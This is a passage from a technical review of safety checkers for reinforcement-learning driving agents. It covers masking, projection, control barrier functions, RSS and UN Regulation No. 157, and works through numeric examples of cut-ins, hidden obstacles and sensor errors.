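Suppose now that the left lane is clear behind the ego vehicle, and the next vehicle in that lane is 53 m ahead, also driving at 30 m/s. The agent decides every 0.4 s and proposes to start the lane change while accelerating at 2 m/s². At that acceleration and decision interval, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 55.8 m, but 53 m is enough if it accelerates at 0.8 m/s² or less. Projection therefore keeps the proposed steering and reduces the acceleration to 0.8 m/s². Replacing the action with the fallback would cancel the whole lane change because the acceleration was slightly too high.

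The method needs a measure of distance between actions, and a list such as left, right and continue has no obvious one. Even with numerical actions, the designer has to decide how to compare steering with braking. For example, at 30 m/s, turning faster by 0.1 radians per second adds 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration. This would count as a smaller change than braking 0.2 m/s² harder if the distance compared only the raw numbers.

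Projection also puts the car at the edge of what is safe, because the nearest safe action lies there. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often leaves few safe actions for the next step, and that a few unsafe proposals in a row can shrink the set of safe actions very quickly. Small rounding errors sometimes left their solver with no solution, so projection needs a fallback too.

### The benchmark on a pendulum and a quadrotor

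In their 2023 benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two standard control problems: balancing an upside-down pendulum and holding a quadrotor drone at a fixed point. They trained with five learning algorithms, repeated each run with ten random seeds, and used the same set of safe states for every method. The agents with a checker never broke the safety limits, while those without one were still breaking them after training had converged.

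On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and intervened least often. Masking continuous actions worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor. The researchers favour masking when the agent chooses from a short list of actions, and replacement with a fallback when actions are continuous. They advise against projection unless the designer already has suitable equations for it.

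The pendulum experiment is only weak evidence about driving, because the researchers could compute the pendulum's safe states in advance, while in traffic the safe states change whenever another vehicle moves. Driving studies covered by the survey also had mixed results. In a cruise control study, the agent learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In a motorway study, the agent reached the goal more often with projection, possibly because the masked agent had only three actions to choose from.

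### A complete example with a mask

The motorway lane-change agent that Krasowski and colleagues published in 2020 combines a mask with a proven fallback. At each decision, the software works through these steps:

1. It removes pointless actions, such as changing left from the leftmost lane.
2. For each remaining action, a planner generates many candidate trajectories that differ in duration, final speed and sideways position. It discards those the car could not physically drive and selects the best of the rest. A lane change takes 2 s.
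3. Set-based prediction computes the areas that the surrounding vehicles could occupy. It covers whole time intervals, so it can't miss a collision between two instants.
4. The checker tests each trajectory against these areas, with full braking appended as described earlier.
5. Actions that pass receive a 1 in the mask, and the others a 0. The agent adds a random number to each action's score and takes the highest. The mask sets the scores of unsafe actions to minus infinity, so they can never win.
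6. If every entry is 0, the verified cruise control takes over.

The researchers first compared three learning algorithms without the checker. They chose proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each training update can change the policy, because it reached the goal most often (in 93.5% of test scenes) and trained fastest. They then trained a feedforward network, which uses only the present state, and a recurrent network, which also uses information from earlier states and so can detect how the surrounding cars have been accelerating.

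The traffic came from highD, a set of drone recordings made at six places on German motorways. Each scene lasts about 12 s. The researchers trained agents with and without the checker, and tested each of them both ways:

| Trained | Tested | Collisions, feedforward / recurrent | Reached the goal, feedforward / recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without checker | Without checker | 0.8% / 1.3% | 97.1% / 95.0% |
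| With checker | With checker | 0% / 0% | 75.4% / 87.5% |
| Without checker | With checker | 0% / 0% | 87% / 87% |
| With checker | Without checker | 27% / 23% | 62% / 25% lower than for agents trained without it |

As before, the collision figures count only crashes that the ego vehicle caused.

Agents that trained without the checker reached the goal 8 to 10 percentage points less often when they drove with it on. Much of the loss in performance therefore comes from the checker's conservative restrictions during driving. Training with the checker did not reduce this loss. The recurrent network performed equally well whether or not it had trained with the checker, and the feedforward network performed worse when it had.

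Training with the checker took one million steps instead of three million, but each step took 5.46 s instead of 0.112 s, so training took 16 times as long overall. The steps were slower mainly because the software had to plan and check every action instead of only the chosen one. If all training happens in simulation, it is faster to train without the checker and add it afterwards. An agent that learns on a real road needs the checker during training, because it must not crash while it learns.

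The protected agents drove at almost the same average speed as the human drivers they replaced, and they never fell below the safe distance, though the human drivers sometimes did. But the recorded traffic was light. The human drivers changed lanes about once in ten scenes, and the trained agents about once in five. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that their agent drives more cautiously than people do in dense traffic, where the areas other cars could reach leave little free road. The 87.5% success rate might well be lower in such traffic.

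### Masks in simulated and urban traffic

The 2020 agent builds on *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues, 2018). The earlier agent took 13 numbers as input and learned to change lanes on simulated highways to stay close to a desired speed. The checker removed actions that would violate a safe braking distance. The agent caused no collisions and did better than a complex set of hand-written rules.

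Urban junctions are harder because traffic also crosses the ego vehicle's path. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski and colleagues defined 63 regular actions for the agent and a fallback as the 64th. Each regular action combines one of three lane choices, one of three directions at the next junction and one of seven accelerations between −4 and 4 m/s².

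Their checker has two parts. The lane check applies the safe-distance condition described earlier. The junction check finds the zones where another vehicle's possible paths cross the ego vehicle's path, and treats each zone as occupied from the earliest time that vehicle could arrive. An action passes only if the planned trajectory, including its fail-safe ending, stays clear of every occupied zone.

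The researchers also trained agents with only one part of the checker switched on. The table gives the share of test scenes in which each agent reached its goal at three junctions in Aachen, with the collision rate in brackets.

| Checker | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane check only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
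| Junction check only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

Only the complete checker prevented every collision caused by the ego vehicle. At the first two junctions, the lane check alone made the agent safer and more successful, probably because the agent had fewer bad actions to learn about. At Heckstraße, though, the agent with only the lane check collided more often than the one without a checker.

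With complete protection, the agent reached its goal in fewer than a third of the scenes. The junction check ignores right of way, so a car that would have to give way still blocks the ego vehicle's path. The researchers left out a fourth, more complex junction because the protected agent mostly stopped there. They expect that adding urban traffic rules could make the checker less cautious. Such rules would also add assumptions to the proof, because the ego vehicle would then rely on others to give way.

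### Control barrier functions

Agents that control steering and acceleration directly need a different kind of checker. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, uses projection. A control barrier function h measures how far the car is from the limit of safety. It is positive when there is room to spare and zero at the limit. The checker allows only actions that satisfy:

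dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

The constant γ sets how quickly the car may use up its spare room. Far from the limit the car can approach it quickly, but at the limit it may not go any further. For a vehicle ahead, h is the gap minus the difference between the two braking distances:

h = gap − (v_r² − v_f²)/(2·b)

If the vehicle ahead brakes at b on a straight road, the condition becomes an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration u:

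u ≤ b·(γ·h/v_r − 1)

Wang sets γ to 3 per second while h is positive, so the required braking increases gradually as h shrinks. A car at 30 m/s may hold its speed but not accelerate when h is 10 m, must brake at half strength when h is 5 m, and must brake fully as h approaches zero. Solving a small optimisation problem gives the permitted steering and acceleration closest to the policy's output.

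This version of h assumes that both cars brake equally hard and that the ego vehicle responds instantly. At equal speeds the braking distances cancel and h equals the whole gap, so the checker would let a car drive at 30 m/s 10 m behind another, while the reference case requires 39.1 m. Wang made these assumptions to keep the formulas simple, and they may be harmless in a simulation where the brakes act instantly. For a real car, h would need to include the full safe distance.

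Wang trained and tested an agent on 3,000 highD scenes, each 40 s long. Without the checker, the agent collided in 3.07% of the test scenes and reached its goal in 83.4%. With it, the agent had no collisions and reached its goal in 93.2%. Unlike in the lane-change study, the checker improved performance here. Wang attributes this to the agent not having to learn safety, so its training can focus on reaching the goal. In the traffic simulator SUMO, where other cars react to the ego vehicle, the agent reached its goal less often with the checker (68.8% of scenes) than without it (88.0%).

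Sometimes no action satisfies all the conditions, for instance after another car cuts in illegally. The checker then stops requiring a safe distance to the car behind, although it still tries to avoid a collision with that car, and allows the ego vehicle more time to restore the gap in front.

### Checking a whole trajectory

A barrier function checks one short step at a time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff let the agent propose two seconds of steering and acceleration at once. Their checker predicts everywhere other vehicles could go, computes where the ego vehicle could drive without entering those areas, and finds the safe trajectory closest to the proposed one. This safe trajectory must end in an invariably safe state.

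The researchers tested this checker with random actions instead of a trained policy. This is a good test because a trained policy might avoid the situations in which a faulty checker would fail. The car caused no collisions and reached its goal in 23.8% of the scenes. In another 11.5%, other vehicles caused a collision. The researchers then removed about a sixth of the 2,816 scenes before training because the checker could find no safe plan from the car's starting state, but a car on the road can't skip such situations.

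The researchers also compared their method with Wang's barrier functions, again with random actions, for plans of 0.04 to 4 s. The share of unsafe outcomes grew with plan length for the barrier functions but stayed at zero for the new method. The barrier functions assume that the vehicles ahead brake as hard as they can in their own lanes, so they can fail to account for a neighbouring vehicle that changes lanes. In one example, this made no difference over 0.4 s but did after 1 s. Wang designed the barrier functions for single steps, and the researchers had to extend them for the comparison. The result is therefore a reason not to use them for long plans, but it gives little evidence of how they perform one step at a time.

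Checking whole trajectories also takes longer. On a server, the checker took 473 ms per plan on average, which is too slow for a car meant to replan every 400 ms. Wang and Althoff expect faster code to reduce this time.

### Limiting speed with a formula

A safe-distance formula can also restrict the agent directly, which takes very little computation. Shi, Smirnov and colleagues (2024), in *SECRM-2D*, describe a controller that chooses an acceleration and a lane every 0.1 s. It must keep a gap of at least:

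gap ≥ ½·(v + v')·r + v'²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f) + ε

Here v is the ego vehicle's current speed, v' its speed at the next step, r its reaction time and ε the clearance that must remain once both cars have stopped, typically 2 m. Solving for v' gives the highest safe speed at the next step, much as in the Gipps model. With the reference braking values, a reaction time of 0.1 s and both cars at 30 m/s, the gap must be 23.75 m. The controller uses its time step as its whole reaction time, but if the brakes need 0.5 s to respond, the gap must be 35.75 m.

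The agent may change lanes only if the gaps to the new vehicles ahead and behind are both long enough. Both conditions use the same value for the ego vehicle's braking, which can cause a mistake because the front gap depends on the weakest braking the ego vehicle might achieve and the rear gap depends on the strongest. If the car behind responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s², and the designer also enters 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle, the calculated rear gap is 17 m. But if the ego vehicle then brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind needs 33.75 m just to avoid hitting it.

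Shi and colleagues report that their controller avoided crashes in simulation during both training and testing, in scenarios that included merging, taking an exit and emergency braking. They found that earlier learned controllers could crash in both phases, even when safety was part of the training objective.

### Why an agent comes to depend on its checker

When tested without the checker, the lane-change agents that had trained with it crashed in about a quarter of the scenes, 18 to 34 times as often as agents that had never had one. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the agents trained with the checker had not experienced dangerous situations during training, so they had never received the high penalties that follow. A mask also prevents the agent from trying unsafe actions. In the example with the car 25 m behind, the policy's preference for changing left can stay at 50% throughout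 training because the agent never gets to change left and see the result.

Replacement and projection cause the same problem in another way. Suppose the policy proposes the unsafe lane change, the fallback keeps the car in its lane, and the car earns 3 points for its progress. If the training software credits those points to the proposed action, the agent learns that changing left earned 3 points, because the reward doesn't reflect the checker's intervention. A penalty of 10 points for each intervention lowers the reward for that proposal to −7, which discourages the agent from repeating it.

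Wang tested such a penalty. It grew with the size of the correction and reached 50 points for a change in acceleration as large as the car's maximum. The table shows the share of test scenes with a collision.

| Agent and test | With checker | Checker removed | Agent that never had a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD, no intervention penalty | 0% | 29.27% | 3.07% |
| highD, with intervention penalty | 0% | 4.33% | 3.07% |
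| SUMO, no intervention penalty | 0% | 4.49% | 0.89% |
| SUMO, with intervention penalty | 0% | 0.77% | 0.89% |

Once the checker was removed, the agent without the penalty also left the road in 18.9% of the highD scenes and 34.2% of the SUMO scenes. With the penalty, it did so in fewer than 0.5% of scenes. The penalty removed most of the agent's dependence on the checker, but it didn't make the policy reliably safer than one that had learned from its own crashes.

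The penalty had a mixed effect on performance. With the checker on, it lowered the share of scenes in which the agent reached its goal from 93.2% to 88.1% in highD, but raised it from 68.8% to 82.4% in SUMO. In the pendulum and quadrotor benchmark, a constant penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. The urban agent lost 10 points whenever no regular action passed the check and the fallback took over, and it still reached its goal in fewer than a third of the scenes.

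The training software could instead credit the reward to the action the car actually took. In the benchmark, this improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement. Some algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation, assume that their training data come from the current policy, and a replacement action may be one that the policy would rarely choose. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty where possible, but warn that an agent might avoid it without learning the task. A lane-change agent could avoid the penalty by never trying to change lanes.

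The safety proof holds for any policy, including one that depends on the checker. That dependence matters when the checker fails or one of its assumptions is false. An agent that has learned to drive as fast as the checker allows will often be right at the safe distance, with no margin if the lead vehicle brakes harder than assumed. An agent that has learned to avoid interventions will probably keep a little more distance.

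### Fallbacks without a proof

Many systems use a fallback or safety check that seems sensible but has no proof of safety. Wang and Althoff list several examples in their review of earlier work. One agent assumes that braking is always safe at a junction, although a car that stops in the middle may block crossing traffic. Another keeps a constant safety gap. Others rely on predicting what nearby drivers will probably do, so they have no protection when a driver does something else.

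A heuristic fallback can still prevent many crashes. In simulation, SafetyNet, a learned planner with a fallback layer, had 95% fewer collisions with that layer than without it. This figure depends on which situations the simulation contained, whereas a proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions.

A highway-merging controller published in May 2026 picks the action with the lowest predicted proximity risk, even if every option is dangerous. Suppose a car merging at 30 m/s can end up either 12 m or 15 m behind another car at the same speed. The controller would presumably choose 15 m. A checker with the reference values would reject both gaps because they are far below the required 39.1 m, and the car would have to slow down before merging. That works only if the checker rejects the merge while there is still enough road to brake.

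Even a system with a proven fallback needs a heuristic for situations the proof doesn't cover. When Wang and Althoff's checker finds no safe trajectory, the car continues along the last verified one. If that trajectory ends, the car follows an emergency rule that carries no guarantee. It brakes fully if it is too close to the vehicle ahead, and otherwise accelerates fully to get away from the vehicle behind. Wang and Althoff kept this rule simple so that others could reproduce their work.

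### Independent checkers in commercial cars

Waymo's separate verification layer checks a trajectory after the learned driving model produces it, so it resembles replacement or projection more than masking. The separation helps less the more often the model and the verification layer fail together.

Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once every 10,000 hours, and the checker misses one dangerous trajectory in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous trajectory gets through once every million hours. But if both were trained on similar data, they may fail in the same situations. If the checker misses half of the planner's dangerous trajectories, one gets through every 20,000 hours.

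A checker that computes safe distances from explicit bounds on how other vehicles move is less likely to share the planner's mistakes. Its calculation still holds in unfamiliar traffic as long as those vehicles stay within the bounds. The checker and planner can still fail together if they rely on the same sensors and those sensors miss a car.

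## Road users who do not behave as assumed

Even a checker that shares nothing with the planner relies on the proof's assumptions about other road users. If a road user violates one of those assumptions, the fallback still runs but may not prevent a collision.

### A lead vehicle that stops faster than its brakes allow

A lead vehicle that runs into a stationary lorry can stop almost instantly, so its deceleration can exceed any value of b_f based on braking. In the reference case, the ego vehicle would need a gap of 95.3 m to stop behind it. Starting 39.1 m behind, the ego vehicle travels 15.25 m during its response time and has less than 24 m left for braking. It hits the lead vehicle 1.3 s after the first crash, at about 26 m/s (94 km/h). Better brakes, capable of 10 m/s², would only reduce the impact speed to 22 m/s.

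The lead vehicle may still be moving after the first crash. If it hits a stationary car of equal weight and the two slide on together, its speed halves to 15 m/s. If they then slow at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle would need a gap of 81.3 m to avoid hitting them. With a gap of 39.1 m, it would hit them at 22.5 m/s.

A designer can fix this with a longer gap or earlier warning. Following at 95.3 m would remove the problem but, as before, make normal motorway driving impossible. With earlier warning, a gap of 39.1 m is enough if the ego vehicle detects the obstruction ahead of the lead vehicle and is already braking at 6 m/s² when the lead vehicle is still 1.2 s from hitting it. If the ego vehicle brakes for only 1 s before that crash, it hits the lead vehicle at 8.4 m/s. Sensors with a view past or over the lead vehicle therefore help a great deal, but nobody can guarantee that the view will always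 be clear.

### An obstacle that the lead vehicle was hiding

The lead vehicle may also swerve around a stationary car at the last moment, leaving the ego vehicle heading for it. Suppose the lead vehicle is 5 m long and changes lanes 20 m before the stationary car. The ego vehicle, following at 39.1 m, first sees the stationary car from 64 m away and hits it at 19.4 m/s (70 km/h). The lead vehicle would have needed to change lanes at least 51 m before the stationary car to leave enough room.

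Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider requiring every car to leave enough room to stop for an obstacle hidden by the car ahead. They calculate that a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 10 m/s² would need a gap of 45 m, even with no response time, and they reject the idea because motorway drivers commonly keep less. RSS instead assumes that the lead vehicle keeps a safe distance from anything it hides. If that assumption is false, the ego vehicle must respond as soon as it can see the obstacle, by braking and, if there is room, steering around it.

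This can cause a crash for which nobody is responsible under RSS. The ego vehicle made a permitted assumption, the lead vehicle behaved improperly but did not hit anyone, and the stationary car may simply have broken down.

A designer can reduce the risk by having the controller keep a longer gap when the view is blocked, for instance behind a lorry. With a gap of 60 m instead of 39.1 m, the ego vehicle can stop in time if the lead vehicle moves out at least 30 m before the obstacle.

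### Cut-ins and the UN criterion

A cut-in can make the gap unsafe without any action by the ego vehicle. RSS puts the main duty on the driver who cuts in. No safe-distance rule can cover every cut-in, because another car can always move in just ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper.

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, therefore specifies which cut-ins a system has to survive. The system must avoid a collision if the other vehicle is slower than the ego vehicle and holds its speed, if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, and if:

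time to collision > v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v_rel is the difference in speed. The time to collision counts from the moment the outer edge of the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. Multiplying both sides by v_rel turns the condition into a minimum gap:

gap > v_rel²/12 + 0.35·v_rel

The next table compares this gap with the RSS safe distance for an ego vehicle at 30 m/s with the reference values.

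| Speed of the vehicle cutting in | System must avoid a crash if the gap exceeds | RSS safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 3.8 m | 56.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 11.8 m | 70.3 m |
| 15 m/s | 24.0 m | 81.3 m |
| 10 m/s | 40.3 m | 89.1 m |

The UN gaps are much shorter because they leave the ego vehicle only enough room to slow to the other vehicle's speed. The RSS distances also allow for the other vehicle braking hard.

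If a car travelling at 20 m/s moves over and is 12 m ahead when its tyre reaches the reference point, the regulation requires the ego vehicle to avoid it. If the ego vehicle responds after 0.35 s and brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by 3.5 m before braking and 8.3 m during it, leaving about 0.2 m. With the reference response time of 0.5 s, the ego vehicle would need 13.3 m even without accelerating, so it must start responding before the tyre reaches the reference point, while the car is still visibly moving over.

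If the other car instead brakes at 8 m/s² from the moment it reaches that point, the ego vehicle responds after 0.35 s but still hits it within a second, at a speed difference of 14 m/s. The criterion doesn't cover this crash because the other car didn't hold its speed. The duty to avoid a braking lead vehicle doesn't apply either, because the cut-in left less than the minimum following distance. In such cases the system may fail to prevent the collision, but under the regulation it must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy.

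### Two reference drivers

An annex to the regulation gives two models of a competent and careful driver, which manufacturers and authorities can use to decide whether a crash was preventable. Both models only brake and never steer.

The first driver notices a cut-in when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. Braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

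The second driver model anticipates more than the first. As soon as the other car moves sideways, the model checks whether that car would enter the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle has passed. It then compares the gap with two safe distances, one for comfortable braking at 4 m/s² and one for full braking at 6 m/s². After a reaction time of 0.75 s, it brakes harder the shorter the gap is.

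The two models can classify the same cut-in differently. Suppose the car in the example is 1.9 m wide, starts in the middle of a 3.75 m lane and moves sideways at 1 m/s. The driver in the first model starts braking 0.3 s after the tyre reaches the reference point and needs a gap of 12.5 m there to avoid a crash. With a gap of 12 m, this driver hits the other car at just under 3 m/s, so the crash counts as unpreventable. The driver in the second model spots the risk as soon as the car starts to move over and is already braking when the tyre reaches the reference point. Even comfortable braking leaves almost 3 m to spare, so the crash counts as preventable.

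The regulation includes both models as guidance and notes that an automated system may be able to prevent some crashes that the human model can't. For the 12 m cut-in, the binding criterion already requires more than the first model achieves.

The annex also applies the first model to obstacles revealed when the lead vehicle moves out. At speeds up to 60 km/h, a driver following 2 s behind can avoid every stationary vehicle revealed this way. The regulation's minimum gap at 60 km/h is 1.6 s, so a system that keeps only the minimum gap can't rely on this result.

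### A neighbour that drifts over

If a neighbouring car keeps drifting towards the ego vehicle, staying in lane leads to a crash. RSS then requires the ego vehicle to look for an evasive manoeuvre that ends at a safe distance.

Braking is often enough to prevent a collision. Suppose two cars drive exactly side by side at 30 m/s, 1.85 m apart, and the neighbour drifts towards the ego vehicle at 1 m/s. They would touch after 1.85 s. If the ego vehicle starts braking at 6 m/s² after 0.5 s, it has dropped 5.5 m behind by then, just enough to clear a car 5 m long. If the neighbour drifts at 1.5 m/s instead, the ego vehicle drops back only 1.6 m before the cars touch.

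Steering away could help, but RSS limits it. An evasive manoeuvre must not break the ego vehicle's duties to other road users, and its sideways acceleration must not exceed a_lat, which is also used to calculate the lateral safe distance. With the illustrative value of 0.2 m/s² used earlier, the ego vehicle would move only 0.18 m aside in the 1.35 s available. A higher limit would permit a real swerve, but it would also increase the sideways distance that cars must keep in ordinary driving. A designer who wants the car to swerve in an emergency probably needs a separate limit for emergencies and a new proof that covers it.

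### An oncoming car in the lane

Two cars approaching each other in one lane at 30 m/s need the 190.7 m gap given earlier for both to stop. RSS lets the designer assume that the car on the wrong side brakes harder than the one in its proper lane.

The calculation fails if the oncoming driver is asleep or inattentive. If the cars start 190.7 m apart and the oncoming car holds its speed, they collide after 3.6 s, when the ego vehicle has slowed to 12.4 m/s and the closing speed is still 42 m/s. A long enough gap would let the ego vehicle stop, but the oncoming car would still drive into it. The ego vehicle can avoid the collision only by leaving its lane, which a lane-keeping fallback can't do.

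Regulation No. 157 covers only divided roads, which rules out most head-on encounters, although a driver can still enter such a road the wrong way. On an undivided country road, a fallback that must stay in its lane cannot avoid an oncoming driver who stays on the wrong side.

### Road users hidden from view

A car can't respond to a person until it detects them. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked car 12 m ahead. With the reference values, the car needs 11.7 m to stop from 30 km/h, so it stops just in time. From 50 km/h it needs 25.7 m and hits the child at 46 km/h. The fallback brakes correctly in both cases, so whether the car hits the child depends on the speed chosen beforehand.

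Under the RSS rule for limited visibility, a car must assume that any hidden spot could contain a road user moving at any speed, unless that would be unreasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define two exceptions. The car need not assume that a hidden road user is moving faster than a set limit, which can depend on the place and on who has priority. It also need not allow for situations that could arise only if someone else had already behaved improperly, such as the hidden stationary car.

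At a junction, the speed limit in the first exception determines how far the ego vehicle must be able to see. Suppose a building hides the main road from an ego vehicle waiting to edge out. If hidden cars travel at no more than 20 m/s and otherwise have the reference values, each can stop within 47 m, so the ego vehicle can edge out once it can see 47 m of clear road. If a car arrives at 30 m/s, it hits the ego vehicle at 24 m/s. With no limit on the hidden car's speed, the ego vehicle could never pull out.

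The same exception is harder to defend for the child. The paper lets a car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't jump into the road, so the car could pass the parked car at 50 km/h without breaking the rule, even though a child might well run out. A designer can choose a stricter value for residential streets, where the paper gives pedestrians priority, but the car then has to drive slowly past every row of parked cars.

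Regulation No. 157 requires even less, because pedestrians may not use the roads it covers. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at no more than 5 km/h, if the impact would be within 0.2 m of the car's centre line. At higher speeds, it only has to reduce the potential for a collision. The requirement doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind a stationary vehicle.

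### How badly others might drive

In each of these cases, designers must choose how much bad driving to plan for. The clearest dispute has been over lane changes. Naumann, Königshof and Stiller criticised a verification method by Pek and two colleagues in *Provably Safe and Smooth Lane Changes in Mixed Traffic* (2019). Mirchevska and colleagues had used that method in their lane-change agent.

According to Naumann and colleagues, the method allows for the vehicle behind in the new lane accelerating fully, up to a threshold above the speed limit, until the lane change is complete. Only then must that vehicle keep a safe distance. With the reference values, a four-second lane change and both cars at 30 m/s, the follower could gain 16 m and reach 38 m/s, if the threshold allows it. It would then need a safe distance of 89.8 m, so the gap behind would have to be about 106 m at the start. The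 average gap was 49 m in the earlier example of a lane with 2,000 cars an hour, so the ego vehicle would have to wait for an unusually large one.

Naumann and colleagues make the opposite criticism, that a later planner applying the method uses a fixed prediction for the other cars, so its safe distances cover only emergency braking. The planner doesn't allow for a driver who reacts late or who closes the gap to keep the ego vehicle out. They conclude that the approach doesn't suit traffic with uncooperative human drivers.

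The objection about large gaps matters less for Mirchevska and colleagues' agent, because it changes lanes only to keep its desired speed on a motorway and loses only a little time if the checker rejects a lane change. But a car that must change lanes to reach its exit can't wait indefinitely for a large gap.

Naumann and colleagues propose to test the other driver's behaviour during the manoeuvre:

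1. The ego vehicle indicates and waits until it has a safe distance to the cars in the new lane.
2. It moves slowly just across the lane marking, while staying mostly in its old lane.
3. It watches the vehicle behind for a set time, 2 s in their example. If that vehicle keeps a safe distance, the ego vehicle completes the lane change.
4. If the other driver closes up, the ego vehicle returns to its old lane.

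At 30 m/s with the reference values, the gap behind the ego vehicle only has to be 39.1 m at the start. The ego vehicle also needs 39.1 m in front and is itself 5 m long, so the whole gap must be 83 m, still far above the average of 49 m. In dense traffic, the ego vehicle therefore depends on another driver making room. The proposed planner checks whether a driver is doing so and looks for another gap if not.

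Their own values allow tighter gaps, with a safe distance at 50 km/h of 3.5 m in front and 23.7 m behind. The front gap is short because they assume the ego vehicle responds in 0.1 s. With the reference response time of 0.5 s, the front gap would be 11 m.

The proposal still depends on other drivers. The ego vehicle can safely return to its old lane only if the driver behind keeps a safe distance until it has left completely. Naumann and colleagues acknowledge that this driver may assume the lane change is final and close up early. The driver in the new lane could also behave well for 2 s and then accelerate. The researchers tested the planner in simulation on one street in Karlsruhe, with one cooperative and one uncooperative driver model, and reported no success rates. The test illustrates how the method works but gives little evidence of how often real drivers would cooperate.

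Regulation No. 157 assumes more cooperation from other drivers. If the vehicle behind is no faster than the ego vehicle, the gap must equal the distance that vehicle covers in 1 s, which is 30 m at 30 m/s. A faster vehicle may have to brake, but at no more than 3 m/s² in an ordinary lane change. If the sensors detect no vehicle, the system must assume one just beyond their range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. For an ego vehicle at 30 m/s on a road with a limit of 130 km/h, the sensors must therefore reach at least 70 m behind. A 2025 supplement, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

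### Whether "not at fault" is enough

For the remaining cases, Naumann and colleagues claim only that the car will not cause a collision, the same limit as in RSS. No wider guarantee is possible for a car boxed in by other traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the RSS rules, including those for limited visibility, but human drivers won't always do so.

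Avoiding fault has a weakness as a safety goal, because a car can hit someone without being to blame. If a pedestrian walks out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that it may therefore approach a crossing at normal speed when pedestrians have a red light. Traffic would hardly move if cars slowed for everyone waiting at a red light, but a careful driver who sees a child looking at a phone by the kerb would probably slow down.

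The RSS duty to evade closes part of this gap, because a car can't simply continue into a crash that someone else has caused. Regulation No. 157 similarly requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely and without causing another. In RSS, however, the duty begins only once the situation is dangerous and the other road user has failed to respond properly. By then the car may have too little room, as with the stationary car revealed at 64 m. The duty doesn't require the car to have stayed further behind the lorry that blocked its view.

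A car can therefore satisfy the fault rule and still crash more often than a human driver. Suppose careful drivers, mostly by slowing early, prevent nine out of ten crashes that other people's cut-ins would otherwise cause. A car that prevents only five out of ten has five times as many of these crashes, even though it is at fault in none of them.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires these systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, UN News (2026) reports. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposed change under which Regulation No. 157 would no longer apply to lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation.

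A designer can have the checker enforce the provable rule that the car doesn't cause a collision, and train the policy to be more careful than that rule requires. For instance, the policy can be rewarded for slowing when a nearby car starts to indicate, or for hanging back when a lorry blocks the view. This extra caution isn't proven, but it doesn't weaken the existing proof, because the checker still has to approve every action.

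## Errors in sensing, timing and the vehicle model

Even if every other driver behaves as assumed, the checker can approve a dangerous action because its measurements can be wrong. The safety proof covers only the measured state, so if the real gap is shorter than the measured one, the proof does not guarantee that the action is safe.

*Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) uses a model with two copies of the state, one true and one perceived. The controller chooses its actions from the perceived state, but those actions change the true state, which determines safety. In the paper's example, a heater must keep a pool between 30 and 40 °C. The controller is provably safe with a perfect thermometer, but not with one that can be wrong by 3 °C. If the thermometer reads 29 °C, the controller may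 heat the water by up to 11 °C, so water that is actually at 32 °C can reach 43 °C.

### Four kinds of error in the reference case

The next table shows how a missed object, a wrong measurement, a delay and an unexpected response by the ego vehicle affect the reference case. In this case, both cars drive at 30 m/s, the ego vehicle keeps the gap that the checker computes as safe, and the lead vehicle then brakes at 8 m/s².

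| Error | Gap kept | Gap needed | Speed difference at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors miss the lead vehicle, and the ego vehicle holds its speed | 39.1 m | No gap is enough | 25 m/s |
| They measure the lead vehicle's speed as 32 m/s | 31.3 m | 39.1 m | 9.6 m/s |
| They measure the gap as 2 m longer than it is | 37.1 m | 39.1 m | 4.9 m/s |
| They detect the braking 0.5 s late | 39.1 m | 60.1 m | 15 m/s |
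| The ego vehicle accelerates at 3 m/s² while responding, instead of 2 | 39.1 m | 41.8 m | 5.7 m/s |

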